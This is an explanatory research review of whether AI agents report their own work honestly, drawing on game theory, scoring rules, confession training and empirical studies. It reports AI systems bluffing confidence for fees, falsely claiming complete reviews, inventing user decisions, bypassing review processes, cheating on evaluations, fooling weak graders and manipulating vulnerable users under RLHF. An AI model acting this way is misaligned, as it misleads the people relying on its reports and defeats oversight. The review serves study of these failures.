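A more patient agent with a fragile reputation bluffs on only some hard tasks. The user would forgive failures if the agent never bluffed, which would make bluffing safe, but one failure would end her trust if it always bluffed, so bluffing wouldn't be worthwhile. When both of the user's beliefs are at 50%, the agent bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. Greater patience doesn't lower that figure, because the user's readiness to trust the agent in the second round adjusts instead.

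An agent can also do the opposite and report low confidence on an easy task. If the user then turns it down, she can't see it fail, which can protect its reputation. But under-reporting benefits the agent only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic agents can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber the honest ones. In equilibrium, under-reporting therefore occurs only if the user thinks the agent is less than 50% likely to be honest, whatever the fee or reward. The strategic agent then reports low confidence on all its easy tasks and high confidence on some of its hard ones.

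The proofs cover two rounds, and the second represents all later work. Arghal and colleagues consider only equilibria in which behaviour depends on the user's current beliefs and able and less able agents follow the same reporting rule. They also exclude second-round outcomes that both sides could improve on. The user in their model considers only the current task, so she never delegates just to learn about the agent.

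The result depends heavily on the payment rule. If the user paid only for success, a bluff on a hard task would earn the fee only 15% of the time, and an able agent with a fragile reputation would bluff every time only if δ were above about 0.80. The game also leaves out rules that score an agent's stated confidence against the outcome.

### A language model as the agent

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. They combined 25 pairs of beliefs about honesty and ability with four values of δ. For each combination, they asked the model for a report 20 times on an easy task and 20 times on a hard one. The prompt stated the true chance of success, so a false report could not be an honest misjudgement.

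The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, which it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. The table shows how often it bluffed on hard tasks, for beliefs at which the user would trust a report of high confidence.

| δ | Robust reputation: model | Robust reputation: theory | Fragile reputation: model | Fragile reputation: theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
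| 0.05 | 55% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
| 0.45 | 58% | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| 0.65 | 75% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

The close match for fragile reputations is partly a coincidence of averaging. Below the threshold, the theory predicts values from 14% to 93% depending on the user's beliefs, while the model stayed between 52% and 62%. The model bluffed more once δ passed the threshold, but it also did so with a robust reputation, where patience should make no difference.

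The model bluffed less than the theory predicts largely because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. The prompt required the model to state the payoff it expected from each report, and in 95% of the cases where these estimates favoured one report, the model chose that report. But the estimates were too pessimistic. They implied a 68% chance that the user would delegate after a high report, when she was certain to, and they valued the next fee at less than half its amount, when the agent was sure to get it.

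In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances. It answered each question twice, once in an ordinary prompt and once inside the game.

| | Ordinary prompt | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Correct answers | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| Extra confidence when right, in percentage points | 28.5 | 13.9 |
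| Correct when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, mostly because its answers became less accurate. Arghal and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt but could not explain the drop in accuracy. The model's confidence also became a much poorer guide to whether it was right, which is stronger evidence of distortion. More than half of its reports inside the game claimed complete certainty.

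These results come from one model, and the prompt told it that it was strategic, that its report need not match the truth and that it should maximise its fees. They show that a language model can misreport for gain when it has the correct information, and that its reporting can depend on how much the future matters, but not how often this model, or a newer one, would do so without such instructions. The share of bluffs on hard tasks also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% to 86% across five versions, and the main results use the version with the lowest share.

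### What the bluffing costs the user

With both beliefs at 50%, half of all tasks are easy. A user earns 0.50 per task by working alone. Delegating earns her 0.75 if the task is easy and 0.05 if it is hard, so an honest agent would raise her earnings by an average of 0.125 per round, or 0.25 over two rounds.

Suppose half of all agents are strategic and bluff on 56% of hard tasks in the first round. Then 14% of all tasks are bluffs, and the user loses 0.45 on each, for an average loss of 0.063 per task. If strategic agents always bluff in the second round, a user who believes every report loses another 0.113 on average. Together, these losses equal 70% of what she would have gained from an honest agent.

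Knowing about the bluffs wouldn't help her in the first round, because the reports for bluffs and easy tasks are identical. The chance of success after a high report would still be 70%, so she would still do best to delegate every time, and she would lose the same 0.063.

Arghal and colleagues calculate that, over all the beliefs they tested, a trusting user loses 68% of the gains from delegation. Of this loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer carry, which even a sophisticated user cannot recover, and the rest comes from taking the reports at face value. The unrecoverable share rises from 59% when users think honesty unlikely to 95% when they think it very likely.

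If every agent were strategic, trusting users would be better off without AI unless more than 64% of agents were able. Even if all agents were able, users would lose 36% of the gains. These calculations assume that agents bluff in the second round, which was not measured. They also assume that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, but a smaller test suggested that less able agents bluff somewhat less.

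### When held work leaves no evidence

The user sees an agent's results only after delegating to it, so a bad reputation can last forever. An agent she doesn't trust gets no tasks, so it can't show that it has improved. The engineer in the running example has the same problem with work she holds.

An agent can also exploit this gap. Arghal and colleagues cite a model by Camara and Dupuis in which an expert recommends doing nothing because inaction reveals less about the expert. An agent that prioritized a clean record over approvals could likewise report doubtful work as defective. The engineer could counter both problems by approving some small jobs from agents she distrusts, or by testing a sample of the work she holds back. Either would mean giving up something now for evidence she could use later.

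### Reviewers who do not share their experience

The Confidence Game models one user, or many who all see the same record. When reviewers don't share their experience, the agent has less to lose by lying. Suppose it does one job for each of 50 engineers. If they never talk, a lie to one has no effect on the other 49, so *n* is zero and the agent never benefits from being honest. If all the engineers still to come hear about each exposed lie, the agent has a reason to be honest until the last few jobs.

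Sharing a full record still doesn't guarantee honesty. Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studies a sender who meets a new receiver each time and privately knows how much he dislikes lying. Every receiver can see all past reports and whether they were true. Suppose the receivers have the manager's threshold of 0.5, each approval is worth 1 to the sender, and only 30% of the work is sound. Without a report, the receivers would hold everything.

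If the receivers know that the sender doesn't mind lying, a patient sender can win approval for at most 30% of jobs on average, the same as by always telling the truth. If they think his dislike of lying might be as high as 0.9, he can win approval for 58% of jobs in his best equilibrium, and nearly half of the work they approve is defective. He lies when his reputation is high and then rebuilds it. But if the receivers think the sender might dislike lying more than he values an approval, this can reduce what less scrupulous senders get away with. For an AI system, the dislike of lying would correspond to honesty training of unknown strength.

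Reviewers also need to share the results of inspections that found honest reporting. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a receiver whose decision to inspect is public, while the sender's conduct stays hidden unless she inspects. Her belief that the sender is honest rises only when an inspection finds that the sender told the truth, and she inspects less as that belief rises.

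Suppose the engineer and the manager both see a 50% chance that the agent is always honest and a 50% chance that it lies on 40% of its jobs. A clean inspection raises the engineer's belief that it is honest to 62.5%. If she publishes only the lies she finds, the manager's belief stays at 50%, so the honest report does not increase his trust in the agent.

Reviewers who want different things from the agent create a further problem. *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2014) models an agent with two audiences whose preferences are opposed. Compared with having no future to consider, concern for reputation makes the agent better off in the long run if both audiences see everything it does, but worse off if each sees only its own part.

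Their 2013 draft describes a middle manager who does two projects for a finance director and a marketing director. The manager finds one kind of work easy and the other hard, and the directors don't know which. Each director pays according to how well the pair of projects suits them, and a compromise project suits both fairly well. For illustration, a compromise project is worth 0.9 to each director and takes 0.3 in effort, while a project that doesn't suit the manager's skills takes 0.5.

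| Behaviour | Total pay | Effort | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does what comes easily, with no thought for reputation | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Compromises on both projects, seen by both directors | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Gives each director what they want, seen separately | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the last case, each director sees a project they like but correctly expects the other project to go against them, so neither pays more. The agent keeps up the effort because stopping would reveal which side it really suits.

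A coding agent could face the same pull if the engineer wanted thorough warnings and the manager wanted short, confident summaries. If it reported to them separately, it could earn a reputation for caution with the engineer and for decisiveness with the manager, and neither reputation would be a good guide to how it behaved with the other person. If both could read everything it wrote, it would have more reason to give one account that served them both.

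### Whose reputation is it?

Most of these models assume a single sender whose character stays the same. But an AI product keeps its name when its developer replaces the AI model behind it, so a reviewer has to decide whether her experience applies to a particular version, to the product or to the developer.

A record is better evidence about the version that produced it than about later versions. Suppose the engineer is 98% sure that the current version is honest. When a new version arrives, she thinks there is a chance *s* that retraining has changed its reporting habits so much that she should be only 60% sure it is honest. Her confidence in the new version is then 0.98 − 0.38*s*. If *s* is 0.2, she is still 90% sure. If *s* is above about 0.63, her confidence falls below the 74% that she needs, and she should go back to holding its work until she has new evidence.

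Replacement also changes incentives. *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* observes that in most models reputation has its strongest effect at the start of a career, when the audience has seen few past actions. This would apply to a new version if reviewers judged it afresh. If they carried over their trust from its predecessor, the new version could use up a reputation it had not earned. A version near the end of its service is in the same position as the agent on its tenth job.

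Whether a version behaves that way depends on its training, as with penalties for exposed lies. gpt-oss-120b responded to δ, which suggests that some models adjust when a prompt tells them how much the future counts. A similar model might report less carefully if it could tell that a project was about to end.

The developer is closer to the theory's long-lived sender, because it loses customers when they discover false reports and it can change how the model reports. But it doesn't write the individual reports, and it loses nothing from lies that nobody discovers. Its concern for future trust therefore protects the engineer, who finds out when approved work fails, better than it protects a manager who may never connect a failure with the report he read.

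## Can rewards be set so that honest reporting pays?

A developer can discourage false reports without relying on lost trust, by scoring each report against what later turns out to be true and training the system to score well. Statisticians know how to design a score so that a forecaster with no other interests does best by reporting honestly. If an agent also gains from approval, the score has to account for that.

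### Scoring a probability

Suppose the agent reports a probability *r* that the work is sound, and everyone later learns whether it was. Let *x* be 1 if the work was sound and 0 if it was defective, and let the agent lose (*x* − *r*)². This is the quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If the true probability is *p*, the agent's expected loss is

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2$$

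Suppose an agent believes an event has probability *p*, reports *r*, and receives a penalty of (*x* − *r*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when the agent reports *p*, so the agent does best by reporting honestly. Small changes to the formula can remove this property. If the penalty were |*x* − *r*|, the agent would do best to report 1 whenever *p* was above 0.5.

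A scoring rule is proper if no report scores better on average than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report scores worse. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) note in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying an expert $5 whatever he says is proper but gives him no reason to be accurate.

Now suppose each reviewer's approval is worth 0.04 to the agent on the same scale, and the reviewers take reports at face value. The agent will exaggerate by up to 0.2, since 0.2² is 0.04, if that brings the report up to a reviewer's acceptance threshold. It will report anything between 0.7 and 0.9 as 0.9 to the engineer, and anything between 0.3 and 0.5 as 0.5 to the manager. If both read one public report, the agent will exaggerate in both ranges. The exaggeration aimed at one reader doesn't change the other's decision, but a third reader with a threshold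 of 0.8 could approve work that has only a 0.7 chance of being sound.

Reviewers who know about the inflation can compensate by requiring a higher reported probability. If the manager approves only work reported at 0.7 or above, the agent reports 0.7 for everything between 0.5 and 0.7, and the manager approves exactly the work he should. The engineer would have to require 1.1, but a probability can't exceed 1. If she requires 1.0, the agent claims certainty for everything above 0.8. The table assumes that every true probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

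| Average result per job | Engineer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Inflated reports taken at face value | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Inflated reports with a higher bar | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The engineer's threshold is too high for her to correct for exaggeration, so she needs the score to count for more. If it counted four times as much relative to approval, the agent would exaggerate by at most 0.1, and a bar of 1.0 would be high enough.

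### When nobody sees what happened to rejected work

These calculations assume that the agent gets a score on every job. In practice, the engineer may find out whether work was sound only if she approves it. If the agent loses points only on approved jobs and gains nothing from approval, it can avoid every loss by reporting less than 0.9. If each approved job also earns it a bonus of 1, it claims at least 0.9 even for work it knows is defective, because it still gains 0.19 points overall.

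A bonus of 0.09 for approval leads to the right decisions by the engineer, whose threshold is 0.9. An honest report of 0.9 has an expected loss of exactly 0.09, so the agent comes out ahead only on work above her threshold. The manager's threshold of 0.5 requires a bonus of 0.25. If the agent received that larger bonus for the engineer's approval, it would inflate its reports to get her to approve everything above 0.7. If it received only 0.09 for the manager's approval, it would lower its reports to get him to reject all work between 0.5 and 0.9.

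This repair works because the result of holding is known. Chen and colleagues give an example in which both options are uncertain. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, and the current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The company pays an expert for improving the forecast of whichever option it chooses. He agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If he says so, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved that forecast. If he also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and he earns 2/9 on average for improving the solar forecast. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had shown in 2010 that no deterministic way of choosing from a single expert's forecasts can make honesty strictly best.

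Chen and colleagues fix this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. They compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per test. If every question might be graded, and the less likely ones count for more when they are, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

To get honest figures for held work, the engineer could approve 1% of it at random and multiply the score on those jobs by 100. If every true probability is equally likely, she would lose 0.0405 per job, or 81% of the 0.05 she gains from honest reports. The manager would lose 0.0025, which is 1% of his gain. Approving a smaller share would reduce the engineer's loss, but the scores would become rarer and larger, which makes them harder to train on. She would also have to keep her promise to approve the randomly chosen jobs, even when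 the report is 0.3 and approving loses her 6 on average.

She would lose far less by testing 1% of the held work without releasing it, only about 0.004 per job at 0.45 per check. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists measuring outcomes before the decision as one repair for this problem, along with making random decisions and scoring experts against each other.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) develops the last of these. Two or more experts make forecasts, one expert's gain is another's loss, and the decision maker acts on the most favourable forecast she receives. In every equilibrium she chooses the best action, without randomising. An expert gains nothing by steering her toward an option that is easier to predict, because it is easier for the rival to predict too. However, two copies of one AI model might make the same mistakes, and then neither would expose the other's.

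### Subtracting the agent's interest

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, deals with the gain from approval directly. The decision maker pays the expert a proper score and subtracts whatever the expert gains from the decision:

$$C(r,x)=S(r,x)-b_{d(r)}(x)$$

Here *S* is the proper score, *d*(*r*) is the decision that follows report *r*, and *b* is the expert's gain from that decision when the outcome is *x*. In the running example, the agent would lose 0.04 each time a reviewer approved. This would cancel its gain from approval, so only the score would matter. The agent doesn't need to know the reviewers' thresholds in advance, because the developer can promise to subtract whatever the agent gains from their decision.

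Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal has this form, so the decision maker has to know the expert's interest in each decision. Suppose the true gain is 0.04 and the developer subtracts 0.03. The remaining 0.01 is enough for the agent to exaggerate by 0.1, so removing three-quarters of the gain only halves the exaggeration. If the developer subtracts too much, the agent understates good work instead.

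Boutilier shows that when the decision maker knows each gain to within a margin δ, the expert can earn at most 2δ by misreporting. The misreports occur near the threshold, where a wrong decision does the least harm. Even so, exaggerating by 0.1 would reduce the manager's benefit by 0.01 per job and the engineer's by 0.05, which is all she gains from honest reports.

A human expert might also refuse to take part if the deductions were too large, so Boutilier calculates the extra pay needed to keep the expert willing. A developer can require an AI system to report. Measuring *b* is harder, because an AI system's interest in approval comes from its training and nobody can look it up. The developer could stop rewarding approval, but user ratings and graders that favour finished-looking work may still reward it.

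### Giving the agent a share

Another approach is to tie the agent's reward to the reviewer's result. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome, when the decision maker always follows the recommendation. Scoring only the prediction rewards the expert for recommending actions with predictable outcomes. If the best action has ten equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast scores 0.1 under the paper's version of the quadratic score. An honest forecast for an action that is certain to end badly scores 1, so the expert recommends the bad action.

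When an expert recommends an action to a decision maker, a reward rule that never rewards bad recommendations can make it strictly better for him to report the action's expected value honestly. It can't do the same for reports of the action's risk or the chance of a particular outcome. All such rules amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. If the price per share rises with the number he buys, that number reveals how valuable he thinks the project is.

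The engineer's bonus of 0.09 is a scheme of this kind. An agent that reports 0.9 takes an 8% share of the engineer's gain or loss, so it gains 0.08 if the work is sound and loses 0.72 if it isn't. An agent that reports 1.0 takes a 10% share, with 0.01 deducted from its reward.

With two reviewers, the form of the report matters. Suppose the agent holds equal shares in the engineer's and the manager's results, and both act on a single recommendation to approve or hold. Together they gain 2 if they approve sound work and lose 10 if they approve defective work, so the agent recommends approval when the probability that the work is sound is above 0.83. That threshold is too low for her and too high for him. If the agent reports the probability instead, each reviewer can apply their own threshold, and the agent has no reason to mislead either of them.

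An agent that receives a share of the reviewer's payoffs takes on the reviewer's incentives, including any that are wrong for the company. With a share in the manager's result, the agent would learn to recommend work at 0.5, even though the company loses 9 from a bad approval.

### Rewarding a confession for honesty alone

Training can also reward a model's report separately from the work it describes. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers a request. The model then receives a message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so admitting to a shortcut doesn't reduce that reward.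 This serves the same purpose as a compensation rule, but nobody has to measure the model's interest in approval.

In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that didn't have those lengths, then admitted in the confession that the counts were wrong.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, so if the model broke instructions in half of them, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations. Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept and stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

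The separation is easy to lose. An engineer who reads a confession will hold the work, so if later training rewards approvals, confessing will again lower the model's reward. Developers may also want to use self-reports to penalise cheating. *HACKTRACE* (2026) trained models to write code and compared such a penalty with one based on a detector trained on the model's behaviour. In the longer runs, cheating was rare under both penalties, at about 1%. But the self-report penalty also fell on honest solutions that passed their tests. These solutions had an average self-report score of 0.30, which rose to 0.37 as training continued, compared with 0.007 from the detector. Honest passing solutions were also less common under the self-report penalty (16.8% compared with 21.5%), although that difference could be due to chance.

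### What the grader has to be able to do

A grader can miss most lies and still reward honesty more than lying. Suppose it accepts 90% of true confessions and 60% of false claims of good behaviour, and every accepted statement earns a reward of 1. Confessing then earns 0.9 on average and lying earns 0.6. But if the model learns to write false accounts that the grader accepts 95% of the time, lying earns more than confessing. An outside gain can also remove the advantage of confessing. If an accepted false claim earned 1.5 because it also won approval, lying would earn 0.9 on average, the same as confessing, even with the original grader.

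OpenAI explains its results by arguing that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. To test this, it trained a model with a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with its answers, so their scores rose while their true quality fell. But its confessions became more accurate, because admitting the trick was the easiest way to score well on them, and by the end it confessed nearly every time it had broken an instruction.

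In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models to judge whether programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the program failed, which a checker could confirm. It could also answer "correct", which earned a reward without being checked. When a program was buggy, a model could therefore always earn a reward by falsely answering "correct", which was easier than finding an input that made the program fail.

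If the bluff pays *b*, a confirmed bug pays *r*, and the model's bug reports hold up with probability *p*, honesty should survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for an unchecked "correct", but is rewarded for reporting a bug only if the bug is confirmed. If 70% of its bug reports are confirmed, the reward for a confirmed bug must be at least 1.43 to make reporting as rewarding on average as saying "correct". If only 20% are confirmed, it must be at least 5. A reward that requires proof therefore discourages a model from admitting defects that it recognises but can't demonstrate.

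Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two code models, four versions of a logic task, and mathematics problems that a model could decline to answer. They measured *p* before training, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended in a collapse of honesty. Some runs just above 1 moved sharply toward bluffing at first, then recovered. Slightly below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at proving its claims before it stopped trying. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four control runs, which gave the same average reward at random, collapsed.

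Raising the reward for bug reports too far makes models worse at recognising correct programs. At a reward ratio of 2, the code models recognised correct programs about as well as before training, but at 3 they classified only 45% and 52% of them as correct. Keeping the reward high until the model's proofs improved and then cutting it worked better. On a harder logic task, this kept honesty at 67% or more in three runs, while models trained at the lower ratio from the start ended at 47% or less.

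Training sharply reduced honest reporting on one of the logic tasks, but a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity could still recover the right answer. The model therefore still represented the truth internally.

### Do trained admissions carry over?

A reward for honest reports is most useful if it also makes ungraded reports more honest. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested how far the effects of a narrow form of honesty training would spread in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. The model learned by imitating these written examples, without a reward or grader.

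They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite much higher prices, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

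The training didn't stop the model from pursuing the secret goals. It also reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, from 72% to 61% of cases. This complicates the result, because confessing meant disobeying an instruction. Asking the model whether it had done harm worked less well than asking about hidden goals. Li and colleagues gave the model its goals in a prompt, and they caution that a model might not be able to describe a goal it had picked up in training.

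One of their experiments used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. When the training examples had the model disown answers it believed and endorse answers it thought false, most of the gain in honesty disappeared. Much of the gain returned when the examples followed the model's beliefs, even though those beliefs were mistaken. A grader that treats every error as a lie could therefore undermine honesty training.

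Honesty training may also fail to carry over if a system has learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used invented documents to teach a model late in its reinforcement learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty but its grader rewarded finishing the task by any means. The model's rate of breaking an explicit promise started high and stayed high, ending at 87%, so that figure alone doesn't show that the new belief caused the dishonesty. A stronger test is to teach the same model the opposite belief about its grader and compare how often it keeps its promises.

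## Do AI systems today report less honestly to people who check less?

In the running example, an agent that reports separately to the engineer and the manager lies far more to the manager, because he never checks. For real AI systems to behave like this, they would have to misreport their work and also adjust their reports to suit the reader. The usual explanation is that training against weak checks teaches this behavior. There is strong evidence that agents misreport and fairly good evidence that weak checks teach misreporting, but little evidence that agents adjust reports on their own work to suit the reader.

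### How often agents misreport their work

Smyth and colleagues measured overclaiming with OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks that they gave to 12 models. In one task, the agent had to review the 100 files of a billing service for security risks. In another, it had to check 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. Each agent wrote a one-page brief and was asked to explain how it had scoped the review. Most models did every task 20 times, for a total of 1,140 runs.

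The coverage test was lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. In 409 of the 774 runs that still fell short, the agent ended by explicitly claiming a complete review, and in 213 it ended without mentioning the gap. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and said it had read all 240 in full.

Agents opened every file in 366 runs, so at most 366 of the 775 claims of complete review, or 47%, were true. On tasks like these, a reader who knew nothing else about a run should therefore have thought such a claim more likely false than true.

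Smyth and colleagues also planted between one and four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot. The false claims probably didn't make the reviews any worse, but they deprived readers of a warning to look again.

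For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Transluce, an AI research organisation, studied about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from its own work and the rest from SWE-chat, the public collection of developers' conversations with agents that Yang and colleagues also used. A language model read each session and looked for overselling, meaning messages that would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture when the agent had the information to give an accurate one. It classed a case as severe if the overselling was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model then argued against each severe verdict.

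In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software design, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a choice each time and saved these choices as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | What counts | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
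| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | False claim of a complete review | All reviews | 35.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | Reports in SWE-chat | 37.2% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce | Any overselling | Transluce's own sessions | 5.7% |
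| Transluce | Severe overselling | Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% |

Much of the gap between 80.4% and 1.8% comes from what each figure counts. The 80.4% figure covers only unfinished reviews and includes silence as well as false claims, while the 1.8% figure covers every session but counts only flagrant or consequential overselling. Transluce's headline figure of "around 2%" applies only to SWE-chat. Across both sets of sessions, severe overselling occurred in about 1.1%.

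The tasks differ too. Smyth and colleagues used long tasks with evidence spread across many files, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. Real sessions include many small jobs that an agent can finish and report accurately. Omissions are also easier to find when researchers have a list of every file the agent should have opened. Transluce says it struggled to catch lying by omission because it had to check the whole transcript for something that wasn't there.

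Three of the figures fall between 34.7% and 37.2%, but that is partly a coincidence. Yang and colleagues had people check one report per session for any unsupported claim, including faulty technical explanations. Transluce's judge checked every message in a session, which gave it more chances to find a problem, but it did not count claims too minor to mislead anyone.

The sixfold difference between SWE-chat and Transluce's own sessions is harder to explain. Transluce's staff study AI misbehaviour and may check agents' work more closely than most developers do, so we would expect this gap if agents were more honest with people who check. But the two groups may also have used different models, set different tasks and written different instructions. Transluce warns that even comparisons between models within its data are unreliable, because people used each model for different work.

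Checking can also make agents look worse, because an agent can't evade a review that nobody has asked for. Transluce separately counted cases in which agents weakened or bypassed a review process without permission. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules.

The problem also occurs outside coding. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) summarises evidence on AI agents that carry out research. It cites one benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also describes a case study in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Such a report can mislead even if every number in it is accurate.

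### Do models admit to cheating when asked?

A manager who can't inspect an agent's work could ask it whether it broke any rules, but *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that he shouldn't rely on the answer. In AISI's hacking tasks, models must find a hidden string of characters without going outside set limits. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system that wasn't part of the task.

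When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models didn't consistently acknowledge these attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since models often described a forbidden action as allowed. A reviewer who asks an agent to list its violations won't hear about a shortcut the agent considers permitted, even if the agent answers sincerely. A reviewer who knows the rules well enough would do better to ask what the agent did and then judge whether it was allowed.

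The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning either, so reading that reasoning wasn't a reliable way to catch it. AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor that read the models' actions. The monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the results as a lower bound. Cheating wasn't clearly related to how capable a model was, and AISI suspects that the details of training matter more.

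### Training against checks that miss things

The idea that training can teach models to fool the people who rate them has been influential since Jiaxin Wen and colleagues published *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* in 2024. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. Smyth and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that this training can make models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. The result is early and comes from older models, but experiments with other models and tasks point to the same mechanism.

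In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users who had little ability to check its work. A user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training.

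The model learned to avoid bad ratings by claiming that the booking had gone through, trying to talk the user out of the trip, or carrying on as if it had never tried to book. Harmful behaviour of this kind appeared within a few rounds of training across the study's tasks. Much like the manager, the user could judge only the model's account of what it had done.

OpenAI's confessions experiment also fits, because the model learned to fool a weak grader only where doing so paid.

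Evidence about commercial models comes mainly from their developers. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. On OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still gave a misleading account of 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This suggests that the training didn't carry over well, but it doesn't prove that the training failed. There are no versions of these models without the training to compare them with, and admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting that a long but feasible one is unfinished.

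### Learning which users to mislead

Williams and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could learn to treat some users differently, using simulated conversations with people seeking therapy. Some users had backgrounds that made them come across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave it good ratings when it encouraged harmful wishes, such as using drugs. The others came across as independent and did not reward such encouragement. The chatbot had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to.

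In each round of training, the chatbot talked with a batch of users, another language model produced the users' ratings, and an algorithm made highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The updated chatbot then talked with a new batch, and this continued until the ratings stopped improving.

The chatbot learned to identify vulnerable users and encourage their harmful wishes, even when they made up only 2% of users, while behaving normally with everyone else. To see why training would favour this, suppose that vulnerable users approve only of encouragement and the rest approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice pleases 98% of users, and one that encourages everyone pleases 2%. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it approves of pleases all users. Training rewards even this gain of two percentage points over giving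 everyone sound advice.

Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to detect. Someone who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable user. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

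This is good evidence that training can produce behaviour that depends on the user. But the two groups of users differed in what they rewarded, and neither was better at checking. The therapy chatbot was also giving advice, not reporting on its own work. In the booking task, the chatbot misreported its own actions, but no user could see the error. A model trained on a mixture of users might learn to admit the error to those who could see a log and lie to the rest. This would be a natural extension of both results, but neither experiment tested it.

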